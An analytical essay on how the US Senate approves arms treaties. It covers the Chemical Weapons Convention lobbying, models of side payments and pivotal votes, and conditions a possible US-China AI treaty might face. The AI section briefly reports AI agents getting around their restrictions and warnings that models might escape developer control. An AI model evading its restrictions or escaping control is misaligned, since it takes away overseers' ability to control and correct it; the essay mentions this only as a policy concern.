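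The companies also had sales to protect, because members of the convention would restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright put the potential loss at $600 million a year, according to Disarmament Diplomacy. Webber warned of losing "hundreds of millions" in a letter quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, and gave the industry's export sales as $60 billion. Albright's figure was about 1 percent of that, enough to hurt some companies but not to threaten the whole industry. Both wanted the convention approved, so their estimates may be high.

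*U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) quotes an association leader who said that every senator he visited "acts surprised" to find the chemical industry behind the convention.

### The argument over smaller firms

Opponents tried to persuade Republicans that the convention would hurt business, despite what the trade associations said. In July 1996 aides to Jesse Helms and Trent Lott called in industry representatives and, by Smithson's account, lectured them for an hour on the havoc the convention would cause. Helms also used a one-page Heritage Foundation brief for a press campaign in twenty states. By late August some Republican aides were refusing to meet industry lobbyists.

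*The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Spring, 1996) cited an expert's estimate that inspections would cost American industry $20 million to $200 million a year. The cost could exceed $1 billion if the convention failed to protect business secrets. In the final debate, one opponent put the direct cost above that range, at "over $200 million a year" (Congressional Record, 1997).

These costs are hard to compare with Albright's $600 million, because her figure was for lost sales. At a 10 percent profit margin, for example, companies would lose $60 million a year, which is within Spring's range for the cost of inspections. The figures alone do not show that joining was cheaper, but the companies most familiar with the inspections wanted to join, which is better evidence.

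Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention had reason to ask about its effect on small companies, which can absorb paperwork less easily than large ones. But *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Moore 1997), a Heritage paper against the treaty, cites a government estimate of only 2.9 to 9 hours of reporting work per chemical. Opponents also relied on the National Federation of Independent Business, which represented over 600,000 small businesses and had expressed "serious concern" in September 1996. In February 1997, the federation denied opposing the convention and said it no longer expected its members to be affected.

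Steve Forbes, the magazine publisher and former presidential candidate, was among the witnesses against the convention at Helms's hearing on business, and suggested that some chemical exports earned "blood money". Smithson writes that Webber was the only panellist whose companies would routinely face inspections. That may be an overstatement, since the Federation of American Scientists also lists a witness from the Dixie Chemical Company.

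Michael Krepon attributes the condition against sending samples abroad more to an early offer by White House staff than to Republican insistence. The Manufacturers Association had already declared its "unconditional support", so the administration did not need the condition to keep the industry's main lobby on its side.

### Retired officers and Bob Dole

Supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention had less help from the military in 1996. That September, former defence secretary Caspar Weinberger gave senators a list of more than fifty former officials who opposed the convention, and supporters had nothing comparable.

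Business Executives for National Security, a group of business leaders concerned with defence, helped change that. Its president, the retired Air Force general Thomas McInerney, used his contacts to recruit other officers. In April 1997 seventeen retired commanders, including two who had signed the opponents' list, endorsed the convention in a letter to Bill Clinton. The White House also publicized endorsements from veterans' groups.

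These endorsements helped Republicans argue that the convention would protect American troops. Ted Stevens of Alaska, who said it was "not an easy position" to oppose his usual allies, told the Senate that he spoke for the men and women in uniform. The officers' endorsements may have made his vote easier to defend, but they probably did not change it, because he had spent a month in Geneva observing the early negotiations and had long wanted a treaty.

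The influence on Bob Dole is better documented. Edward Rowny, the general who had campaigned against SALT II, was on the 1996 list of opponents but later changed his mind. Joseph Biden told the Senate that Rowny ran into Dole in the coffee shop of the Watergate Hotel and urged him to hear the case again. Dole agreed, a White House official briefed him, and he then endorsed the treaty.

Dole no longer had a vote, but many Republicans were still undecided. Shortly before the debate, the White House counted eight Republicans firmly in favour and eleven leaning that way. In the end, 29 voted yes. Several had told Clinton they were waiting to see what Lott would do, so the late endorsements by Dole and Lott probably explain more of the increase in support than months of public campaigning do.

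### Editorials, polls and letters

The public campaign was still large. More than twenty organizations shared information through the Poison Gas Task Force, which Parachini chaired. Tax law restricted lobbying by many non-profit groups, so the task force concentrated on public education and other groups lobbied the Senate.

The National Security News Service, a small organization, sent editorial writers more than 800 information packets and followed up with hundreds of calls. Parachini counted 171 editorials supporting the convention in 102 newspapers and 17 opposing it in nine. Arms control groups distributed 27,000 postcards to activists, and more than 30,000 customers of Working Assets, a politically active telephone company, sent messages to the Senate. Supporters also appeared on at least 72 talk radio shows.

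Opponents had fewer editorials on their side but close ties to conservative senators. The Center for Security Policy, a Washington think tank, sent 26 faxes against the convention, compared with the task force's 18. Jon Kyl visited other senators with Kathleen Bailey, an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, so that she could argue the technical case. Conservative activists such as Phyllis Schlafly warned that the treaty would make chemical attacks more likely (*Senate Should Reject the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1996).

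The task force also commissioned a poll, in which 84 percent of 1,000 adults supported a treaty banning chemical weapons. Smithson calls the poll independent, but Parachini drafted the questions with one of the polling firms. Moore objected that almost anyone would say yes to ending the threat of chemical weapons. Opponents publicized their own poll of 900 people, which found disapproval of the convention. The two results probably reflect the wording of the questions more than views of the treaty, which few Americans had studied.

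The evidence that this campaign changed votes is weak. Parachini thought that senators facing re-election in 1998 were especially likely to notice the letters and press coverage. But *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC* (Parachini, 1997) reports that 10 of the 16 Republicans up for re-election voted no, or 63 percent, compared with 41 percent of the other Republicans. Connie Mack of Florida also voted no, although eight newspapers in his state had published 13 editorials supporting the treaty.

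Moore, who had spoken to undecided senators, gives some evidence on the other side. They told him that their constituents did not care about the convention, but that critics would accuse them of favouring poison gas if they voted against it. As an opponent, Moore had no reason to exaggerate this pressure. Editorials may therefore have worked mainly by making a no vote embarrassing, even where voters were indifferent.

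The campaigners may have had more effect on procedure. Parachini says Senate staff credited a letter from legal experts with persuading Helms not to hold more hearings on the Constitution. An administration official, not Helms himself, also told Parachini that the poll had led Helms to drop some of his demands.

### Campaigns over other treaties

Presidents and their opponents had used outside groups before. In 1963 John F. Kennedy encouraged the Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which the magazine editor Norman Cousins helped to organize. The table compares the committee's campaign with the main ones over SALT II and New START.

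| Campaign | Resources | Main targets | Evidence of votes moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens Committee, 1963 | Civic, business and religious leaders, advertising, White House help | The public and undecided senators | Public support grew, but the Joint Chiefs and Kennedy's assurances also influenced senators |
| Committee on the Present Danger, 1979 | Former officials such as Paul Nitze and Eugene Rostow, reports, testimony | Undecided senators and the press | No floor vote to test it, though many senators stayed undecided |
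| Americans for SALT, 1979 | A coalition of treaty supporters | The public and undecided senators | No floor vote, and the treaty did not gain a secure two-thirds |
| New START supporters, 2010 | Republican former secretaries of state, retired commanders, Catholic bishops | Undecided Republicans | Thirteen Republicans voted yes, but the White House was also bargaining with them |
| Heritage, 2010 | Policy papers, a new lobbying arm, conservative activists | Republican senators | Twenty-six Republicans voted no, but many had their own objections |

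Opponents have an easier job in these campaigns because delay can be enough to stop a treaty. The Committee on the Present Danger only had to keep enough senators unsure about SALT II until events hurt the treaty's chances.

Supporters need advocates whom the other party trusts. Religious leaders can make a moral case, but a Republican senator worried about a challenge from the right probably gets more protection from a Republican former secretary of state or a general. Even that protection has limits. The conservative organizer Paul Weyrich published a letter telling Lott "I no longer consider you a friend" after Lott voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

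### When an industry supports its own regulation

The chemical industry had not always favoured treaties. Parachini notes that it opposed the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war, and the Senate did not consent to it until 1974. The protocol required no inspections, but it also set no trade penalties for countries that stayed out, so companies had little to gain from the United States joining.

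By the 1990s a treaty required fewer new sacrifices from companies. Congress had ordered the destruction of the American stockpile in 1985, so they were not giving up a future market for weapons. They also already had to follow export controls and environmental rules. An industry that governments have barely regulated would face a bigger change and probably resist more.

Companies also care whether their competitors have to follow the same rules. *From Trigger Point to Entry into Force*, a September 1996 editorial in a journal on chemical weapons, observed that nearly all the other large chemical-producing countries had ratified the convention. Their factories would face inspections too, so American companies would not be at a disadvantage. If the United States stayed out, its companies would avoid some inspections at home but lose sales abroad. An industry will usually support joining when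 it expects those losses to outweigh the burden of inspections, including the risk to its trade secrets.

The trade penalties cannot fully explain the Manufacturers Association's position, because it had supported a ban since at least the mid-1980s, long before the convention was close to taking effect. Companies probably also wanted to help write the rules and to improve their reputation after a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their early involvement allowed them to test the inspections before senators had to judge them.

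The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty had no comparable business support. Parachini warned in 1997 that no domestic group had both the political power and the economic stake to support it as chemical companies had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. The nuclear weapons laboratories came closest, but a test ban restricted their own work, and their directors supported it cautiously. Polls had shown for decades that the public favoured a test ban, but the Senate still rejected the treaty.

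## What sets the price of the last votes

Editorials, generals and trade associations can make it easier for a senator to vote yes, but a president with 58 votes still needs nine more to reach 67. How much the president must offer those nine senators depends mainly on how reluctant the last of them is, and on whether they bargain one by one or as a group.

### A worked example

A senator will vote yes without a side payment if what he likes about the treaty at least offsets the harm he expects from it and from angry colleagues or voters. The others want a payment large enough to make up the difference. In a ranking of all 100 senators from most to least willing, the 67th is pivotal because his vote completes the two-thirds.

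Suppose 58 senators would vote for a treaty without any payment. Another 15 have doubts but would trade their votes for new weapons spending. The most willing of them wants $1 billion, the next $2 billion, and so on up to $15 billion. The remaining 27 will vote no whatever the President offers.

A weapons budget is one policy for all 100 senators, so the pivotal senator sets the price. If the President needs the votes of nine doubters, and the most willing would settle for an increase of $1 billion, the next for $2 billion, and so on up to $9 billion, then an increase of $9 billion satisfies all nine. The eight more willing doubters get more than they would have settled for. Winning the same nine votes with a separate favour for each senator would cost $45 billion in total.

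The same money may drive away senators who supported the treaty because they wanted fewer weapons. Suppose three of the original 58 would vote no if the increase went above $8 billion, and four more if it went above $12 billion.

| Increase in weapons spending | Doubters won | Doves lost | Yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| $8 billion | 8 | 0 | 66 |
| $9 billion | 9 | 3 | 64 |
| $12 billion | 12 | 3 | 67 |
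| $15 billion | 15 | 7 | 66 |

The doves have raised the price of passing the treaty from $9 billion to $12 billion in weapons spending, and the treaty fails again if spending goes above $12 billion. If a fourth dove objected at $8 billion, the count would never rise above 66, so weapons spending alone could not pass the treaty. Jimmy Carter faced a similar problem in 1979, when the spending that Sam Nunn wanted risked losing the votes of George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire.

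### Bargaining alone and bargaining together

If we again leave the doves aside, a doubter who would settle for $5 billion cannot get $20 billion by holding out, because the President can replace him with the tenth doubter for $10 billion. But if all 42 senators outside the original 58 agree to vote as one colleague tells them, the President has nobody else to turn to. That colleague can then ask for as much as the treaty is worth to the President, which might be $30 billion.

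Jon Kyl came close to that position in 2010. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Kreps, Saunders and Schultz quote a newspaper report that Republicans were "essentially deputizing him" to make a deal on New START. They count at least 30 exchanges between Kyl and the administration from August 2009 to November 2010. Kyl opposed the treaty, but Lamar Alexander, who had said of him, "when he talks, we listen", voted for it.

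A negotiator can demand larger concessions only while his colleagues would rather follow him than make their own deals. Kyl's colleagues had a good reason to stop following him, since the modernization money he had obtained was available to all of them.

### Does a dovish president pay more?

People often say that only Richard Nixon could have gone to China, because nobody suspected him of being soft on communism. *To Agree or Not to Agree*, an article in International Security, notes that scholars have mostly stressed such advantages that hawks have in making peace. Kreps and colleagues ask how much more a dove would have to give for the same agreement, and they call this extra amount a ratification premium.

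In their model, an American politician values military spending according to this formula:

U = (1 − m) + g × m ÷ (m + f)

Here m is the share of national resources that the United States spends on its military, f is the adversary's share, and g is how hawkish the politician is. The first term is what remains for everything else. The second is the United States' share of some disputed international good, multiplied by how much the politician cares about that good. This share grows with the country's relative military strength.

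A hypothetical example shows why a dove has trouble persuading other people. Suppose the United States spends 15 percent and its adversary 10 percent. A treaty would cut those shares to 14 and 5 percent, but the adversary might cheat and stay at 10.

| Politician | No treaty | Both sides comply | Adversary cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (g = 0.9) | 1.390 | 1.523 | 1.385 |
| Dove (g = 0.4) | 1.090 | 1.155 | 1.093 |

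A hawkish president gains from an arms control treaty only if the adversary complies, so if he signs it, a senator who has not seen the intelligence can infer that compliance is likely. The senator learns nothing from a dovish president's signature, because a dove wants to spend less on weapons anyway and gains even if the adversary cheats.

A dovish president can solve this problem by winning over an endorser, a senator who knows as much as the President about the adversary and is more hawkish than the pivotal senator. Kreps and colleagues argue that the endorsement is informative even if everyone knows the President secured it with a side payment. The endorser would demand more to support a dangerous treaty than a safe one, so other senators can judge the treaty by the size of the side payment.

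This idea is neat, but it requires other senators to know whether $85 billion for nuclear weapons work was the price of a safe treaty or a dangerous one, which is hard to judge. In the model, a partisan senator who wants to deny the President a victory also demands the same extra payment as a hawkish one who is more worried about Russia. And the model assumes that the treaty and the payment take effect together, which was not true of the New START money.

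Kreps and colleagues tested the argument by comparing Nixon's SALT I with Carter's SALT II, and George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty with Barack Obama's New START. Each pair has one agreement from a Republican president and one from a Democrat.

The second pair is the more persuasive, because the two treaties set fairly similar limits. John Kerry called Bush's treaty "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered", but the Senate voted 50 to 45 against an attempt to strengthen its verification and then approved it unanimously. Obama's treaty had its own inspections, yet he had to bargain for months. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, told Kreps that Bush could have relied on "trust us" but that legislators did not trust Obama to have made the best deal.

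Carter spent most of 1979 looking for a senator to endorse the SALT treaty. He failed with Henry Jackson and then with Howard Baker, the Republican leader, whose demands White House aides had expected to be "huge and well-publicized", which left Nunn. Lawton Chiles, a Florida Democrat, explained Nunn's influence by saying that SALT "hurts your head" and that senators without time to study it looked for a colleague they trusted. Carter said years later that Nunn had used the treaty "in a legitimate fashion" to get more defence spending.

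Four cases cannot isolate the effect of a president's reputation. Russia invaded Georgia between the Moscow Treaty and New START, and Carter faced the Soviet brigade in Cuba and the hostages in Tehran. To win votes, Nixon also agreed to new weapons and supported Jackson's amendment. Kreps and colleagues answer that Nixon wanted both anyway, and they quote Henry Kissinger saying as much about the weapons. But most of Obama's modernization programme would probably have gone ahead without a treaty, so by the same test he also conceded less than the headline figure.

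The wider record weakly supports the same conclusion. Kreps and colleagues list 15 major agreements with Moscow since 1945. The Senate approved all nine that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed, but the difference was not statistically significant in their analysis.

Jesse Helms is harder to fit into the model. Kreps and colleagues expect endorsers to ask for defence programmes, because a favour on an unrelated subject would make their assurances about national security look as if they were given in return for it. Helms could ask for the State Department's reorganization because he was offering a place on the Senate's schedule rather than an endorsement.

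### What larger samples show

*Public Opinion and Senate Treaty Ratification* (Jeong 2020) found that senators' general ideology predicted their votes on New START and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty better than anything else it measured. Jeong compared senators' liberal or conservative voting records with membership on the Foreign Relations Committee and public opinion in each state, which he estimated from national polls and census data.

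Jeong found that state opinion had no clear effect on treaty votes once he took senators' ideology into account. It did have a clear effect when he left ideology out, because conservative states tend to elect conservative senators. He concludes that voters influence treaty votes indirectly, through the kind of senator they choose.

By his estimates, a majority in every state supported New START, from about 57 percent in Arkansas and Oklahoma to about 80 percent in Hawaii and Connecticut. Twenty-six senators still voted no, at little risk, since 83 percent of Americans polled in December 2010 had heard little or nothing about the treaty. A president can therefore use ideology scores to rank senators roughly from most to least willing, but not to learn what each one wants.

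Conservative senators are also more likely to add reservations, according to David Auerswald and Forrest Maltzman's study of 796 treaties. Buys reports that the study found the Senate attached reservations to 20 percent of the treaties, and did so more often after the Cold War consensus on foreign policy broke down.

Buys collected data on 380 multilateral treaties that the United States joined between 1960 and 2009, counting understandings and declarations as well as reservations. The Senate attached conditions to 11 or 12 percent of these treaties in the 1960s and 1970s, 21 to 26 percent in the 1980s and 1990s, and 34 percent in the 2000s. Reservations alone show no consistent trend, so the growth came from the milder understandings and declarations. An earlier study by Kevin Kennedy found conditions on 15 percent of treaties from 1795 to 1990, with little change over time, which suggests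 that the rise is recent.

These figures are a poor measure of price. Most of the treaties they cover had nothing to do with weapons, and a treaty with one harmless declaration counts the same as the Chemical Weapons Convention with its 28 conditions. The figures also exclude side payments.

A treaty also takes up Senate floor time that could go to domestic laws. In *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (2015), Kelley and Pevehouse followed 352 multilateral treaties the United States had signed. They expected presidents with many allies in Congress to spend their time on domestic laws instead of treaties, and the results fit that expectation. A president whose party held half the seats in Congress took nearly three years longer to send a treaty to the Senate than one whose party held 35 percent. The Senate approved an average of 8.5 multilateral treaties in presidential election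 years, when it passes fewer domestic laws, and 4.2 in years with no national election.

### The treaties that never reach a vote

All of this research has a selection problem, because presidents seldom submit treaties they expect the Senate to reject. Jeong cites this as one reason so many recorded votes are nearly unanimous. The votes therefore make consent look easier than it would be for a treaty picked at random.

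For the same reason, the average known price is probably lower than the average for all possible treaties. Suppose ten possible treaties would cost $2 billion, $4 billion and so on up to $20 billion in side payments, and the President will pay no more than $10 billion for any one. He submits only the five cheapest, so a researcher who studies those finds an average price of $6 billion, while the average for all ten is $11 billion.

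Kelley and Pevehouse reduce the problem by including treaties that presidents signed but kept from the Senate. Of the 352 treaties in their database, 320 had gone to the Senate, and the United States had ratified about three-quarters of all 352. But no database can include a treaty that a president never negotiated because he thought the Senate would reject it. Their database also doesn't show what negotiators gave up in the text to make a treaty acceptable.

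Presidents can also avoid making concessions to win the last votes by using executive agreements, which do not need two-thirds of the Senate. Peake, Krutz and Hughes (2012), in *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making*, found that Obama in his first three years used executive agreements about as much as earlier presidents but treaties far less. The Senate approved only 19 treaties during his administration, the fewest since Gerald Ford's presidency, according to *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*.

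### The arithmetic for 2010 and 2027

New START needed seven Republican votes in 2010 and got 13. That was a third of the 39 Republicans who voted, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record.

*Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026) reports that the Democratic caucus gained nine seats in the midterm elections and will hold 56 from January 2027. A treaty with the caucus's full support will then need 11 of the 44 Republicans if everyone votes, compared with 20 of 53 before the election.

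| Situation in 2027 | Votes needed | Democratic yes votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 vote, all Democrats in favour | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| Three Republicans absent | 65 | 56 | 9 of 41 |
| Three Democrats absent | 65 | 53 | 12 of 44 |
| Four Democrats vote no | 67 | 52 | 15 of 44 |
| Four Democrats vote no, three Republicans absent | 65 | 52 | 13 of 41 |

Defections hurt a treaty's chances more than absences do. The President has to replace every Democrat who votes no with a Republican. If three Democrats are absent, he needs only one extra Republican, because the number of votes required falls by two. A Democrat who dislikes a treaty but does not want to defeat it can therefore help by staying away.

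Some Democrats could plausibly defect. The party's nine gains include seats in Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Mississippi, South Carolina and Texas, and Peltola ran as an independent-minded moderate. Senators from such states may want to show voters they are tough on defence, and could ask for side payments of their own, as Nunn of Georgia did.

The number of willing Republicans is harder to estimate. If a third voted yes, as in 2010, a treaty would get 14 or 15 Republican votes and pass with three or four to spare. The Senate's rejection of a disability rights convention in December 2012, which Kelley and Pevehouse attribute to a lack of political support, suggests a lower number. The convention failed 61 to 38, five votes short of two-thirds, and only eight of the 46 Republicans voting supported it. The same share in 2027 would give a treaty about eight Republican votes, three too few. These two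 results give only a rough range because the 2012 vote was on a rights convention rather than an arms treaty.

Changes in the Senate's membership support the lower figure. Of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START, only Lisa Murkowski of Alaska seems likely to be in the new Senate, since Democrats have won Susan Collins's seat in Maine. John Thune, John Barrasso and Roger Wicker voted no, and none was up for election in 2026. Democrats also took Republican seats in some competitive states, so the eleventh most willing Republican may now be quite conservative.

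Kreps and colleagues expect polarization to raise the side payments Democratic presidents must make and to reduce the arms cuts they can get approved. But Donald Trump will be president until January 2029, so he would submit any treaty to this Senate. If all 44 Republicans voted with him, he would need 23 of the 56 Democrats, and the pivotal senator would be a Democrat.

Under the model, senators would have less reason to suspect Trump of wanting arms cuts on any terms, but Democrats would have a partisan reason to deny him a success. Nixon in 1972 and Ronald Reagan in 1988 easily won over Democratic-majority Senates, but the parties were less polarized then.

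## The conditions and payments an AI treaty would probably need

No treaty on artificial intelligence is before the Senate. Senators and governments have commented publicly on an AI agreement, but the conditions and payments discussed here are mostly inferences from how the Senate handled earlier treaties.

### A narrow agreement and a broad one

The conditions and payments needed to win Senate approval would depend on what the treaty limited. A narrow agreement would let all AI development continue, but the United States and China might promise to test their most advanced models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

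A broad treaty would limit training, the computing process that produces a model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would cap the computing used in any training run, ban research that leads towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and track AI chips to check compliance. They think the plan would work technically if governments adopted it today, but admit that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

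A separate document, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, puts similar ideas into treaty language. Its writers admit they are not well versed in international law and call their numbers guesses. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require governments to report runs above 10²² in advance to a new international agency. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site open to inspection.

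At the speed the draft assumes, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold and two years to reach the ban. A data centre with 100,000 of them could reach the ban in under three hours.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took a small step towards a narrow agreement when they met in Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The Chinese statement was almost identical but used "AI" where the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Yet the White House had said that both countries would use that term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments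 also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

The channel still has few known rules. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that the public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear when the dialogue began. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced its launch, but six days later EconoTimes still described the talks as due.

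On 20 November Bessent told a television interviewer that Trump and Xi had also agreed on human control of military AI when they met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second promise is narrower, since it would leave minor actions to machines. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

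Trump told the United Nations in September that he rejected limits on AI development because he considers the technology critical to American superiority, according to the Greek news site Enikos (2026), which cited Politico. Xi was more cautious in Washington, where he said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). A broad treaty would therefore probably need a different American president or an event that changed Trump's mind.

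### Where senators stand

On 23 September, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use advanced models. They wanted "technological verification" of the terms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Most of their requests would fit a narrow agreement. But they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They compared the task with the nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow.

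Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, wants to go further. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office.

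Other Democrats mainly want the United States to stay ahead. In November 2025 Chris Coons of Delaware and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced *S. Res. 490* (2025). It would have the Senate affirm that American "primacy" in AI is a national imperative and that American companies must build the next generation of models in the United States. Coons argued that American prosperity and safety depend on "our ability to win the AI race" (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance*, 2025). BillTrack50, a legislative database, lists three sponsors from each party and shows the resolution still in the Foreign Relations Committee.

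Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, has focused on chips. He accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts joined his news conference on the same day that she and the rest of Van Hollen's group sent their letter. So at least some senators who want an AI agreement with China also want to deny China advanced chips.

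Republicans are divided too. In September, John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to fast-track a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced models, warning that an AI that improved itself might escape human control. Rand Paul objected that the requirement could apply to search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Steve Daines of Montana praised Trump's engagement with Xi but said it was "very important that we continue to lead" in AI, as IANS reported in *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). Members of both parties supported US leadership in AI at a June hearing, according to Quaggin's *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (2026).

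Even if every Republican in the next Senate backed him, Trump would need more Democrats than the 17 who signed Van Hollen's letter. Signing it does not commit them to a treaty that hasn't been written yet. Democrats may also distrust anything Trump negotiates with Xi. Ron Wyden of Oregon has already accused Trump of "giving away the store to China".

### Likely conditions

The table lists eight conditions that senators would probably seek. The precedents are real, but the other two columns are inferences.

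| Condition | Closest precedent | Would China have to agree? | Could it wreck the treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification that the United States can monitor compliance | New START condition 2 | No | Yes, if the standard were impossible, like the "high confidence" test struck out in 1997 |
| Annual compliance reports | New START condition 10 | No | No |
| Warrants for inspecting private data centres | Chemical weapons condition 28 | No, but it could copy the rule | Unlikely, though inspections could suffer |
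| Protection of trade secrets and model weights | Chemical weapons condition 18, on samples | Yes, if the treaty gave inspectors copies of models | Yes, if inspectors could never examine a model |
| No relaxation of chip export controls | Chemical weapons condition 7 | No, unless the treaty promised it chips | Yes, if it expected chips in return |
| Exemption for defence uses | Chemical weapons condition 26, on tear gas | Yes, if the treaty covered military AI | Yes, for a limit on training |
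| Senate consent before technical thresholds change | New START's understanding on missile defence | Yes, if the treaty let an agency change them | Possibly, because the limits could become outdated |
| Consultation on withdrawal | New START condition 1 | No | No |

Senators would presumably also repeat their rule on treaty interpretation and cap American contributions to any new agency, as they did for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

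The monitoring certification would be harder to give honestly than the one for New START. Satellites that can photograph missile silos would not reveal whether a Chinese company had skipped a safety test or hidden an incident. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its own AI agents had got around their restrictions. If a company can miss that in its own systems for that long, American intelligence could easily miss something similar in China.

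This matters less for a narrow agreement, because China would gain little military advantage from hiding an incident. A president could reasonably certify that the United States would detect any violation large enough to matter. A secret training run could be much more dangerous and might last only hours. The data centre it needs would take far longer to build and would use a lot of power, so a broad treaty would have to rely on finding chips and buildings before anyone used them.

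Private companies own most of the American computers that inspectors would want to see, so senators would almost certainly demand the 1997 warrant rule again. The rule would work less well for AI, because a company could finish a suspicious training run and delete the records before a judge ruled.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would cause a bigger dispute, because anyone who copies them has the model. The *Tentative Draft* would require governments to give the new agency copies of reported models on request, and China and Russia would have permanent seats on the agency's 15-member council. Few senators seem likely to accept this, even with the strict security the draft promises. Senators might accept inspectors examining a model on American soil, using computers that never left the building. China would probably insist on the same arrangement, so each country would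 have to trust tests on machines the other controlled.

A promise not to relax chip export controls would be popular with both parties and do the President little political harm at home, but it could rule out the concession China most wants from him. The Chinese government has complained that the chip bills in Congress "would severely undermine the international economic and trade order". The Commerce Department nevertheless tightened the controls again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and according to AsiaOne the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, is still the best one that China can buy under licence. If senators made it clear early enough that they would demand this condition, it could therefore prevent a treaty from being signed. The *Tentative Draft* also has a preamble about preserving "access to the benefits" of AI, which opponents could attack much as Jesse Helms attacked the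 chemical treaty's article on trade.

One of the export control bills, Cotton's, could help a treaty. It would require location tracking on advanced chips and make exporters report any that customers diverted. A broad treaty would need similar technology, though tracking every chip inside the United States would go well beyond Cotton's aim of keeping chips from China.

An exemption for defence would be easy to add to a narrow agreement, and China would probably want one too. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules requiring human supervision of autonomous weapons and barring AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If those rules became law, a treaty commitment to human control would add little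 to what American forces already had to do.

The same exemption would ruin a broad treaty. A large model trained for the Pentagon could have the same dangerous abilities as a commercial one, and China would claim an exemption for its own military. The *Tentative Draft* would allow exceptions by a two-thirds vote of the council, but its examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

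Under the draft, the head of the agency could change the training limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless a majority of the council approved it. The United States would have one of 15 votes and no veto, so foreign officials could tighten an American obligation without the Senate's consent, which raises a constitutional concern. But requiring a two-thirds Senate vote on every change could take years, while better training methods let developers build stronger models with the same amount of computing. Senators could consent in advance to any limit between, for example, 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, and require a new vote only for limits outside that range.

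Some senators would want the President to consult them before withdrawing from the treaty, and he would give up little by agreeing. Others would want a promise that he would be prepared to withdraw if China abused the treaty, similar to the promise Bill Clinton made to Trent Lott, and he could agree to that as well.

### Likely side payments

Senators would also want things that don't belong in the treaty. The table shows what a president could offer, who would probably value it and whether it would be compatible with a limit on training.

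| Payment | Senators likely to value it | Compatible with a broad limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Armed Services Committee members from both parties | Only if the systems did not need larger training runs |
| Secure computing | Senators worried about Chinese theft | Yes, and inspections would be safer |
| Domestic chips and energy | Sponsors of S. Res. 490 | Poorly |
| Government testing bodies | Maria Cantwell of Washington and others who signed Van Hollen's letter | Yes |
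| National laboratories | Senators from states such as New Mexico, Tennessee and California | Yes, for work on verification and safety |
| Help for workers | Sanders, Warren and other Democrats concerned about jobs | Yes |

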